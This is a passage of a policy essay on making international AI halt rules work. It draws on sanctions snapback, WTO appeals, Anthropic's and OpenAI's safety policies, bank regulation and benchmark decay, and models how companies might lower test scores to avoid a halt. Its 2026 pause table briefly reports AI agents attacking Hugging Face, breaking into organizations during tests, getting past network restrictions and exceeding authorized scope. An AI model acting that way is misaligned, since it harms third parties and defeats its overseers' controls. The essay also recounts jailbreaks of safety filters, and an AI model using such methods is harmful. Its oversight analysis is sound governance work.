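Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could block nearly every later step that needed approval. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that in September the sanctions committee had no chair and no experts. Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the experts' mandate on 17 September. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports 11 votes in favour and 2 abstentions, enough to pass without the vetoes. Sievers and Daws had noted in 2020 that the resolution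 did not explicitly say which body would run the restored sanctions, and they could only presume that the old committee would return.

The United States has since accused Russia of breaking the restored rules. In a statement that VOA published, a US envoy alleged that Russia had supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that in October the US ambassador to the UN added fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to the allegations and announced plans for a monitoring panel outside the Security Council. These claims come from one side of the dispute, and the Council has no panel of experts to check them.

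Iran's own conduct is harder to interpret, because nobody can tell how it would have responded to the sanctions in peacetime. Britain says that Iran has not given inspectors access to its nuclear sites since June 2025, but that was before the snapback and the month of a 12-day war with Israel. Israel and the United States began further strikes in February 2026. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* describes a letter dated 2 December in which Iran's envoy still maintained that the resolution and all its mechanisms had expired. But Russia and China, which were not under attack, also refused to accept the result.

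The restored sanctions had some effect. By June the committee had received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, so some governments evidently treated it as binding. The UK Foreign Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate* maintains that the sanctions remain binding on every UN member. A government that wants to enforce them can cite the six resolutions, which it could not have done if Russia or China had vetoed their return. An automatic AI halt might similarly give willing governments legal grounds to cut off a company's chips or customers, even if the company's home state refused to recognize the halt.

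### Rulings that stand unless everyone rejects them

Trade diplomats had automated the adoption of rulings two decades before the Iran deal. Until 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required every member's agreement. The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded that year, reversed the rule. A panel of experts hears the dispute, and the members adopt its ruling unless all of them, including the government that won, agree to reject it. The same rule applies to permission to retaliate against a government that does not comply.

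In return, the losing government got a right of appeal to a standing Appellate Body. It had seven members with four-year terms, and three of them heard each case. But the WTO still appointed members by its ordinary rule of consensus, so a single government could block any appointment.

The United States complained that the WTO's Appellate Body exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines. From 2017 it blocked all new appointments, and the sitting members' terms expired one by one. By 11 December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear a new appeal. Under WTO rules, member governments cannot adopt a panel's ruling until the appeal is over, so a losing government can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The United States did this in 2020 after losing a case about its tariffs on Chinese goods, and Indonesia did it in 2022 after losing one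 about its ban on exporting nickel ore.

The United States stopped appeals at the World Trade Organization by blocking the appointment of appeal judges, the one step that still needed every member's agreement, so it never had to win a vote against a ruling. In 2020 the European Union, China and other members set up a substitute for appeals among themselves, but it binds only the governments that join, and the United States has not joined.

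Even when the Appellate Body was working, an automatic ruling did not always change what a government did. In 1998 the WTO ruled against the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The following year, as the rules provided, the United States got permission to impose tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. The EU accepted the tariffs rather than lift the ban. Governments did comply with many other rulings, but a penalty of that size would mean little to a government whose leading AI company earns tens of billions of dollars a year.

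A halt treaty could close the gap that the United States used. Testers could stay in office until their successors arrived, and a finding could stand if the appeal body failed to sit within a fixed time. Blocking appointments would then prolong the halt, so the home state would no longer have a reason to block them, but its rival would. It might be better for the parties to approve a long list of testers and judges when they sign, so that a lottery could fill every vacancy without a vote. They could also pay several years of the body's budget in advance.

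### From a score to an order

Some critics in the AI safety field make the more basic objection that nobody has convincingly shown how tests of a model's capabilities would feed into government decisions. Defenders of if-then commitments reply that testing for danger and then adding safeguards has changed what companies do and has influenced legislation. Both sides are partly right. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI ask large developers to set out how they assess catastrophic risks, but neither makes a test score trigger a government order to stop.

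The treaty drafts leave much of this connection unspecified. A minister enforcing Scholefield and colleagues' pause would need a law authorizing her to order it, and the company could ask a court to suspend her order. Unless the state had settled these matters beforehand, an automatic duty under the treaty would become an ordinary political decision at home.

Each state could avoid this by passing the necessary law before the treaty takes effect. The law could make large training runs depend on a licence that lapses when the testing body publishes its finding, and give ministers no power to extend it. Data-centre operators would then break the law if they kept the run going. Courts could review whether the testers had followed the protocol but not whether a halt was wise. A later legislature could still repeal the law, and a government could fail to prosecute anyone who broke it. But either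 would be visible, whereas a minister with discretion can put off a decision.

### Halting earlier but not later

A fixed rule can leave officials some discretion. Under one-way automation, they must order a halt as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but they may order one earlier if they see a danger that the test missed.

Suppose a test catches 70 of every 100 dangerous models. If officials may add halts but not cancel them, and they catch half of the other 30, the total is 85. If they may also cancel halts, and they waive a third of the 70 under pressure, about 47 remain. Adding the same 15 brings the total to about 62, fewer than the test catches alone. Whether discretion helps therefore depends on whether officials can only add halts or also cancel them, and on how easily others can pressure them.

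One-way automation protects against a home state that wants to delay a halt, but officials could still halt a harmless model to please a rival. The drafters could deal with this by making early halts expire quickly. The 30-day limit on emergency threshold changes in Scher and colleagues' draft is a weak safeguard against a dangerous model, but it would work well here. An early halt would end after 30 days unless members voted to extend it, while a halt triggered by the test would continue until they voted to end it.

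### Small steps in place of one stop

With a single large stop, one test result can be worth a great deal of money. Suppose a halt costs a company $5 billion and begins at 100 passes out of 200. If the company's model has exactly 100 passes, its home state can save it the whole $5 billion by getting one pass struck out. Suppose instead that the company loses an eightieth of its training compute for each pass above 60, until it has none left at 140, with its costs rising in proportion. Each of those passes then costs the company $62.5 million. The home state may still dispute the score, but it has much less to gain by doing so.

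*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes rules for how American companies divide their computing power. Each company would have to spend a minimum share on serving outside customers, perhaps 70 percent, and another on safety research that it publishes, perhaps 25 percent. That would leave 5 percent for making its models more capable. The government would measure the models' capabilities, for example with an index that combines many benchmarks, and adjust the shares. The safety share would begin at about 5 percent, so that officials could correct mistakes in the scheme before raising it. A full pause is the extreme case, in which companies spend all their computing power on customers.

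The group considers rules based on shares of computing power harder to abuse than rules based on judgments about safety, because they apply equally to every leading company and a government that lets one company cheat is easier to catch. In principle, it thinks the best regime would instead limit the risk that outside assessors attribute to each company, for example to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. But it expects companies to press the assessors to find their models safe, and it doubts that institutions can easily resist this pressure.

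Small steps have weaknesses too. The AI Futures Project estimates that holding the shares constant would gain most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, when it is worth least, so the steps would have to become steeper as capabilities rose. Cutting a developer's computing power does not make a finished model less dangerous if it can already help a novice make a weapon. A treaty could use gradual limits for training in general and keep an immediate stop for models that cross a specific red line. The proposal also assumes that one government can enforce it at home, and the group concedes that the United States and China would find it harder to agree on auditors.

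### Lifting the halt

A rival that gains from delay can keep a halt going indefinitely if everyone must agree to lift it. Scher and colleagues' draft has this problem, because any council member can veto the technical body's decision to let a paused run resume. For the treaty as a whole, they suggest conditions including two that testers could not measure: a research field that has spent several years successfully solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and a consensus that its methods work.

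Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the limit on training when states have met them, from termination conditions, which end the agreement for good. He prefers raising the limit in gradual steps to lifting it once and for all. He judges possible conditions by four tests. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it without making anything safer. Verifiability is whether everyone can see that it has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves states to change their minds, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

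| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit has no built-in end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
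| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are Finke's qualitative judgments, and some are open to question. He rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, although he notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm. He also points out that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose.

He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. For governments that suspect each other more than they fear AI, verifiability should probably come first. If they cannot check whether a condition has been met, they have to rely on whoever judges it, who then becomes the next target for pressure.

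Progress in safety research does best on accuracy, but one of Finke's examples shows how a fixed test of it can mislead. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper about filters that block harmful requests, testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to get past the filters, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. The system might then have met a relaxation condition. But when the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people found such methods within five days. A treaty could require an open challenge as well as a fixed number of hours, but neither would rule out a better attack a month later.

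A fixed date is much easier to check. But companies can prepare for it, and everyone who wants the limit to end or continue knows exactly when to lobby. The AI Futures Project adds that an international agreement could leave large amounts of computing power unused for research, which would allow very rapid progress once the agreement ended. Gradual increases would reduce that risk.

The treaties in Finke's survey, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, offer little guidance because none sets criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Their clauses mostly deal with states that want to leave before the goal is reached. The lack of such criteria is only weak evidence that they cannot work, since several of these treaties were meant to last indefinitely and did not need them.

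Finke recommends a five-year limit. The new organization's conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the states would have to accept them. If they could not, they could agree to extend the limit by two years or let it end. Because the limit ends by default, the arrangement favours a state that wants to resume development, which only has to refuse every draft until the five years run out. If the limit continued by default, a state that wants to keep its rival from moving ahead would have the same advantage.

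Halts on a single model are easier to handle, because passing another test can be the condition for lifting them. After the developer repairs the fault, testers repeat the protocol with fresh tasks and, if the treaty requires it, a stricter threshold. If the model passes, work resumes unless members vote to extend the halt until a set date. The testers need a deadline, because a slow test would help a rival as much as a veto would. If they miss it, a reserve team that the parties chose in advance could take over, because counting the missed deadline as a pass would reward the home state for obstructing the testers and counting it as a failure would reward the rival.

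A state can also escape a halt by leaving the treaty. Finke would allow withdrawal with four months' notice after extraordinary events, mainly in case a state outside the agreement suddenly caught up. He would leave the clause out if there were no such state. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A home state could give notice on the day of a finding and cut an indefinite halt to four months.

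The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons contains a possible remedy. A state that has given notice to leave remains bound until any armed conflict it is taking part in is over. An AI treaty could likewise keep a departing state bound until any halt on its companies had ended. But no state with nuclear weapons has signed the nuclear treaty, and no member has tried to leave, so nobody knows whether a powerful government would respect such a clause.

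## How a costly automatic halt distorts the measurement

Leaving a treaty or refusing to enforce a halt is conspicuous. A home state can avoid both if no tester ever reports that its company's model has crossed the threshold. When a council still has to vote after a test, opponents of a halt can accept the score and argue that the safeguards are good enough or that the cost is too high. Under an automatic rule, these arguments can no longer prevent a halt, but the opponents still have the same money at stake, so they can only fight over the finding.

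### Why a bigger consequence hides more models

Take the earlier example of a halt that costs a company $5 billion and begins at 100 passes out of 200. The company can lower its score by any method that the protocol leaves open, such as submitting a weaker version. Let the cost of removing d passes be 20d² million dollars. It rises steeply because the company uses the easy methods first, while the later ones need more people to cooperate and carry a greater risk of exposure. Hiding the model pays as long as

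20d² < 5,000, which means d < 15.8.

A model with an honest score of 114 has to lose 15 passes to fall below the line. That costs the company $4.5 billion, which is less than the halt would cost, so the company gains by doing it. A model with an honest score of 115 has to lose 16, which costs more than the halt. The company therefore avoids the halt for every model with an honest score between 100 and 114. If crossing the line only obliged the company to add safeguards costing $50 million, it would gain by hiding a model only if the honest score was exactly 100.

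The cost formula is an assumption, but the pattern is the same whenever larger reductions cost more. A strict protocol helps by making each pass harder to remove, but even if it made removal five times as expensive, the company would still gain by hiding models with honest scores up to 106.

Distortion also makes a clean result less reassuring. If 20 percent of new models are dangerous, and an undistorted test catches 90 percent of those and raises no false alarms, a model that passes has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. If pressure lowers the catch rate to 50 percent, that chance rises to 11 percent. A severe consequence can also protect people less than a mild one. A halt that prevents all the harm from 50 percent of the dangerous models prevents 50 percent of the total harm, while safeguards that prevent 60 percent of the harm from 90 percent of them prevent 54 percent.

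Testers who know that a positive finding would trigger an automatic halt may judge doubtful cases negative, which distorts the results even if nobody falsifies a score. One AI company committed to pausing at written thresholds, and someone who worked on its policy has described how that affected its assessments.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the safety requirements for the next level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that this promise was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

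Much of Anthropic's 2023 policy was specific. The company would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as computation. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin so that the tests would trigger early. A model would reach the threshold for the danger of copying itself and surviving without human help if it had a 50 percent success rate on a listed set of tasks.

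But the halt could be temporary. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause and then examine whether the test had been "overly conservative". If it had been, Anthropic would write new tests, amend the policy with its board's approval and resume training. Anthropic would therefore both pay for the pause and decide whether the test had been too strict.

The escape clause was narrow at first. Anthropic wrote that it would not count other companies' models when it judged how much danger its own added, because doing so could start a race to the bottom. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how this changed.

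| Version | When Anthropic could do less than the full safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | By default; the stronger safeguards apply if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals adopt them too |

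Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was stricter in one respect. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. But the new version no longer specified tests in advance, because Anthropic's best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and a fixed test might miss new dangers or overstate old ones. The threshold for self-copying became a checkpoint that led to more testing instead of stricter safeguards, since Anthropic now believed that level of ability did not require them.

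Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy, and its public record of changes still lists the lapses (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Another set was not designed to establish the promised sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded, among other lessons, that the policy needed more flexibility. Omitting elicitation techniques lowers scores, so that lapse favoured the company, but there is no evidence that anyone intended it.

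In May 2025, the same month it activated its stricter ASL-3 protections, Anthropic dropped the requirement that they stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It explained that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model by getting around its filters than through theft. The explanation is plausible, but a company can relieve the pressure of a threshold by easing what it requires, as well as by disputing the finding that a model has crossed it.

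Under Anthropic's policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

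### Why Anthropic dropped it

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, so its own doubts made a weak case for action by others. Second, governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness first. Third, a single company probably could not meet the requirements at the higher levels. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had judged the strictest level of security against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

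Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A public roadmap of safety goals and a report on risks every three to six months replace the general promise to pause. Version 3.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still commits the company to delay development in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model (roughly, one that could automate AI research) and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, but the delay lasts only while Anthropic believes that it has a significant lead. The second is when every rival with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Anthropic judges whether the conditions hold in both cases.

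Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described in his post about version 3.0 how the old policy had affected the company's judgment. The next levels would have required protection against state-backed thieves, which he thought Anthropic could achieve in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by slowing down to much the same effect. Declaring that a model had reached those levels could have been extremely damaging to the company, and he saw little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had "actually made unreasonable calls".

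His account is valuable because he worked on these decisions and it is unflattering to his employer. But he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and he uses the pressure as one of his main arguments for it. Outsiders also have no good way to check that the calls were reasonable, since the closest ones rested on judgments that the company found too subjective. His testimony is good evidence that a costly consequence puts pressure on the people making the finding, but not that the pressure changed any result.

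Karnofsky's contrast between the two levels is perhaps more useful to treaty drafters. The requirement to block weapons-related requests was hard but achievable, and he believes it produced stronger filters than Anthropic would otherwise have built. At the higher levels, the company saw no way to comply. People who can meet a requirement have a reason to work on it, but those who cannot can avoid the consequence only by disputing the finding or changing the rule.

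Williams and Freund reach a similar view of the incentives. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they prefer, though their first reaction was rather negative. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they still think dropping the promise makes it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic admits such a risk in a report and justifies the release anyway, this will not cause the alarm that a broken promise would. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and will effectively be "grading its own homework".

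Other critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects their reactions. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held to account for breaking its word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, said that as far as he could recall, AI companies that promise an expensive safety measure always renege "as soon as the bill comes due", with one partial exception. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he called this poor judgment. The policy always allowed Anthropic to revise it, but people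 who relied on it, including some who did so when choosing where to work, had heard it described as a firmer commitment.

Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry, that without a line that could halt development, danger might grow gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Pressure distorts a threshold, but without one there is no point at which somebody has to decide whether development continues.

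Anthropic's later revisions suggest that pressure was not the only difficulty, because the company kept changing its threshold for automated research after the automatic pause had been removed. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined the threshold as either a model that could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that was plausibly due to automation. In July, version 3.4 added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if Anthropic estimated that AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and even honest people with little to lose would have found it hard to apply.

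### The halts that happened in 2026

OpenAI made its requirements depend on rivals before Anthropic rewrote its policy. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets its danger levels, and announced that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than an unconditional right to match a rival's weaker safeguards, but OpenAI decides whether each is met. A company facing an expensive requirement can therefore dispute what its rivals are doing as well as what its own model can do. Karnofsky has pointed out how hard it is for one company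 to know another's safeguards, or the abilities of models that the other uses only internally.

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work in 2026.

| Date | Company | What it stopped | Reason | Written threshold or judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls | It could not rule out the Critical level for cyber capability | Written level, applied with judgment |
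| August | OpenAI | Training aimed at deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face | Judgment |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models' break-ins at real organizations during tests | Judgment |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools | An agent that got past network restrictions | Judgment |
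| September | OpenAI | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests | Judgment |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models; a six-week delay to its next training run | A proactive step, according to its chief executive | Judgment |

Reuters reported the first Astra pause in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, and OpenAI described the longer training pauses in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, attributed the September pause to the agent that got past the network restrictions, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

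Only one of the six halts depended on a level that a company had written down in advance. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserved its strictest treatment for the Critical level, which required safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI still had to decide what "could not rule out" meant and which work to stop. On 1 September it declared that Astra, its flagship model, had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began a limited release with the most advanced cyber abilities held back. This counts against the idea that companies always avoid such findings, but it fits the idea that the consequences of a finding affect whether a company makes it. By the time OpenAI announced the finding, it had prepared safeguards that let it release the model anyway, and the announcement also advertised how powerful the model was.

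The other halts mostly followed incidents, some of them already public. They show that a company can stop quickly without a rule requiring it, at least for a few weeks and at a time of its own choosing, but not that it will stop because of a test score alone. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the November measures. Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. It did this less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the delays costly and said that no safety risk had prompted them.

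Amodei (2026) announced the measures in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing to hold one back in November, nine months after it had dropped most of its requirement to do so. In April, thezvi had promised to admit to being wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The pause lasted six weeks, which is arguably too short to settle whether it met that condition. A company can also make a voluntary pause as short as it likes, and a rival state could not rely on it.

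### Bank supervisors who had to act

American bank supervisors have worked under fixed triggers for much longer than AI companies have. In the 1980s they let many insolvent savings banks stay open, hoping they would recover. Politicians sometimes helped the owners. In 1987, five senators met regulators who were examining Lincoln Savings, whose owner had raised money for them. Lincoln collapsed two years later, costing taxpayers about $3 billion.

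Congress responded in 1991 with a law that took some of the choice away. Under prompt corrective action, supervisors must act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Capital is the value of what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it measures the losses the bank can absorb before depositors or their insurer lose money. The table gives a simplified version of the main levels in 2008.

| Category | Capital | What follows |
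|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 10 percent of risk-weighted assets | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | At least 8 percent | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8 percent | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and supervisors limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6 percent | Supervisors must impose further measures, such as a sale of shares |
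| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2 percent of total assets or less | Supervisors must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

*Bank Regulation*, a 2011 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the law had worked during the financial crisis. Every failed bank that had gone through the law's process after its capital fell caused a loss to the insurance fund. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through the process. Capital figures had lagged behind the banks' troubles. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, still met the standard for "well capitalized" on the day regulators closed it in September 2008.

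Part of the lag would occur even if everyone were honest. A bank with $100 million of loans and $10 million of capital reports a ratio of 10 percent. If borrowers will fail to repay $4 million but the bank has not yet recognized the loss, its true ratio is 6/96, or 6.25 percent. It belongs two categories lower, but no trigger applies until it revises the value of its loans. Test scores can lag too, because users may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities after the testers have finished. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this by requiring a halt in sales to new customers if a released model turned out to pass a test it had earlier failed.

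Supervisors' own findings about banks' capital also caused part of the lag. In May 2008 the savings bank IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company. Its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let it record the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept its capital ratio just above 10 percent. Below that line, IndyMac would have needed permission to take the brokered deposits it relied on. It failed in July, costing the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion. A government might similarly help its country's leading AI company avoid crossing a halt threshold.

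The Office of Thrift Supervision also had money at stake, because it lived on fees from the institutions it oversaw, and Washington Mutual alone paid more than a tenth of its budget. Congress abolished the agency in 2010 but kept prompt corrective action, which the regulators had defended on the grounds that it made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to raise capital. Under that rule, supervisors could still be slow to see trouble, but they could no longer leave a bank open for years after its own accounts showed that it was nearly insolvent. The law also requires an inspector general to investigate whenever a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, which helped to expose the IndyMac decision.

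### Keeping the finding honest

Drafters can reduce the pressure on testers or help them resist it in several ways. The best evidence concerns who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. But a treaty body could adopt all of them by drawing testing teams by lottery, paying them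 from a common fund and having a second team repeat some tests.

A reviewer's independence also depends on friendships and future jobs. Anthropic requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company, and the individuals involved to have no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. It also prefers organizations that do not depend on AI companies for their income. Karnofsky admitted that such reviewers are hard to find, because many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as the safety researchers and could become major donors to the non-profits best able to do the work. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers. This makes the reviewers somewhat more independent of Anthropic's managers, but not of the company itself.

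Smaller steps reduce a company's motive to distort its score. In the earlier example of a gradual rule, each pass above 60 cost the company $62.5 million. If lowering the score costs the same as before, removing one pass would gain the company a net $42.5 million, removing two $45 million, and removing three only $7.5 million. It would therefore remove at most two passes, compared with up to 15 under the single stop. Every company would lower its score by a similar amount, so drafters could allow for this when they set the scale. They cannot do this with a single line, because the companies with the most to hide distort their scores the most.

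The Government Accountability Office recommended considering additional triggers for banks, because signs such as poor loans or weak earnings often appeared before capital fell. For AI, using several indicators helps most when some come from outside the company. If a rule requires three of five warning signs and a model shows all five, a state that wants to hide this must discredit three of them. That is harder when outsiders supply some of the evidence, such as reports from companies that AI agents have attacked. But extra indicators are useful only if testers can apply them, and Anthropic's repeated attempts to define automated research show that some important dangers have no such measure yet.

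Penalties for misreporting must be very large to work alone. Hiding a model that scores exactly 100 saves the company $4.98 billion after the cost of removing one pass. If inspectors detect this one time in five, only a penalty above $24.9 billion would deter it. If they detect it four times in five, about $6.2 billion would be enough. Drafters should therefore spend first on detection, through repeat tests, protected whistleblowers and full logs. A huge penalty also recreates the original problem, because someone has to find that misreporting took place, and the company will fight that finding just as hard. A shorter halt for developers who report their own models would give them a reason to come forward before they are caught.

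Karnofsky's experience suggests another remedy, which is to make sure that a company can do what a finding requires. If a halt ends once the developer installs safeguards that exist and that it can afford, its engineers can work on those safeguards and not only on the score. Anthropic's roadmap of public goals follows this idea. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed one goal, an automated system for finding ways round its own biological-weapons filters, almost three months before the deadline. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success, and easy goals can be as misleading as low scores. For some dangers no adequate safeguard exists, and any exit the developer could achieve would make the halt a formality.

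### From one company to rival states

Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise would not apply to states that were bound to one another. A company that pauses alone loses ground to every rival. A treaty could require the others to stop as well, which would reduce the company's loss from a finding and so its motive to hide one. If $3 billion of the $5 billion in the example represents ground lost to competitors, a halt that covers every member's leading developers costs the company only $2 billion. It would then gain by hiding models with honest scores up to 108 instead of 114. A halt that stops only the model above the threshold would not reduce the motive in this way. The scope of the halt therefore affects how honestly companies are likely to test.

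A treaty is harder to change than a company's policy, which increases the pressure on the finding. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, and its own board approved each one. When the old rule became too burdensome, the company could say so and rewrite it, which Karnofsky preferred to constantly arguing that its models were below the thresholds. A government that cannot amend a treaty without its rival's consent can only leave, refuse to comply, or pressure the testers. Governments have misreported their budget deficits when a fixed rule penalized honest figures.

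States can also put pressure on staff and testers in ways that companies can't. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report breaches anonymously, and it promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns. A government can classify the same kind of report and prosecute anyone who discusses it. It can also refuse visas to foreign testers, or threaten the jobs and families of testers who are its own citizens. Financial independence gives testers little protection against this, so a treaty would need testers from several countries and a copy of every log kept outside the home state's reach.

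A company that tests itself has no opponent checking its work, but a treaty provides one. The rival state wants a positive finding about as much as the home state wants a negative one, so it will look for weak elicitation, discarded runs and missing logs. Its experts should therefore be able to watch every test and demand a repeat. But they will also exaggerate, and the two states' biases cancel out only if both have similar access to the model, which is unusual because the home state's access is usually better.

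## Keeping fixed protocols up to date

Honest testers with full access to a model can still produce a useless finding if their test is out of date. The parts of a halt rule go out of date at different speeds. Test tasks can become too easy within about a year. A proxy such as training compute, used because nobody can measure the danger directly, becomes a slightly worse measure of that danger every month. A description of the danger, such as a model that can coach a novice to make a biological weapon, may stay valid for decades. A halt rule will become unreliable if the treaty never updates these parts, but governments will lobby anyone with the power to update them.

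### Tests that models outgrew

In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best score at launch was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 percent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 percent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to OpenAI's own table, which would correspond to solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI now keeps private.

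The problem set also changed, because many of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. A month later Epoch AI released a new version that dealt with errors in 42 percent of them. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all 19 faults had made the grader reject correct answers, a model that solved every problem would have scored 31 out of 50, or 62 percent, and a treaty with a threshold of 70 percent could never have stopped it.

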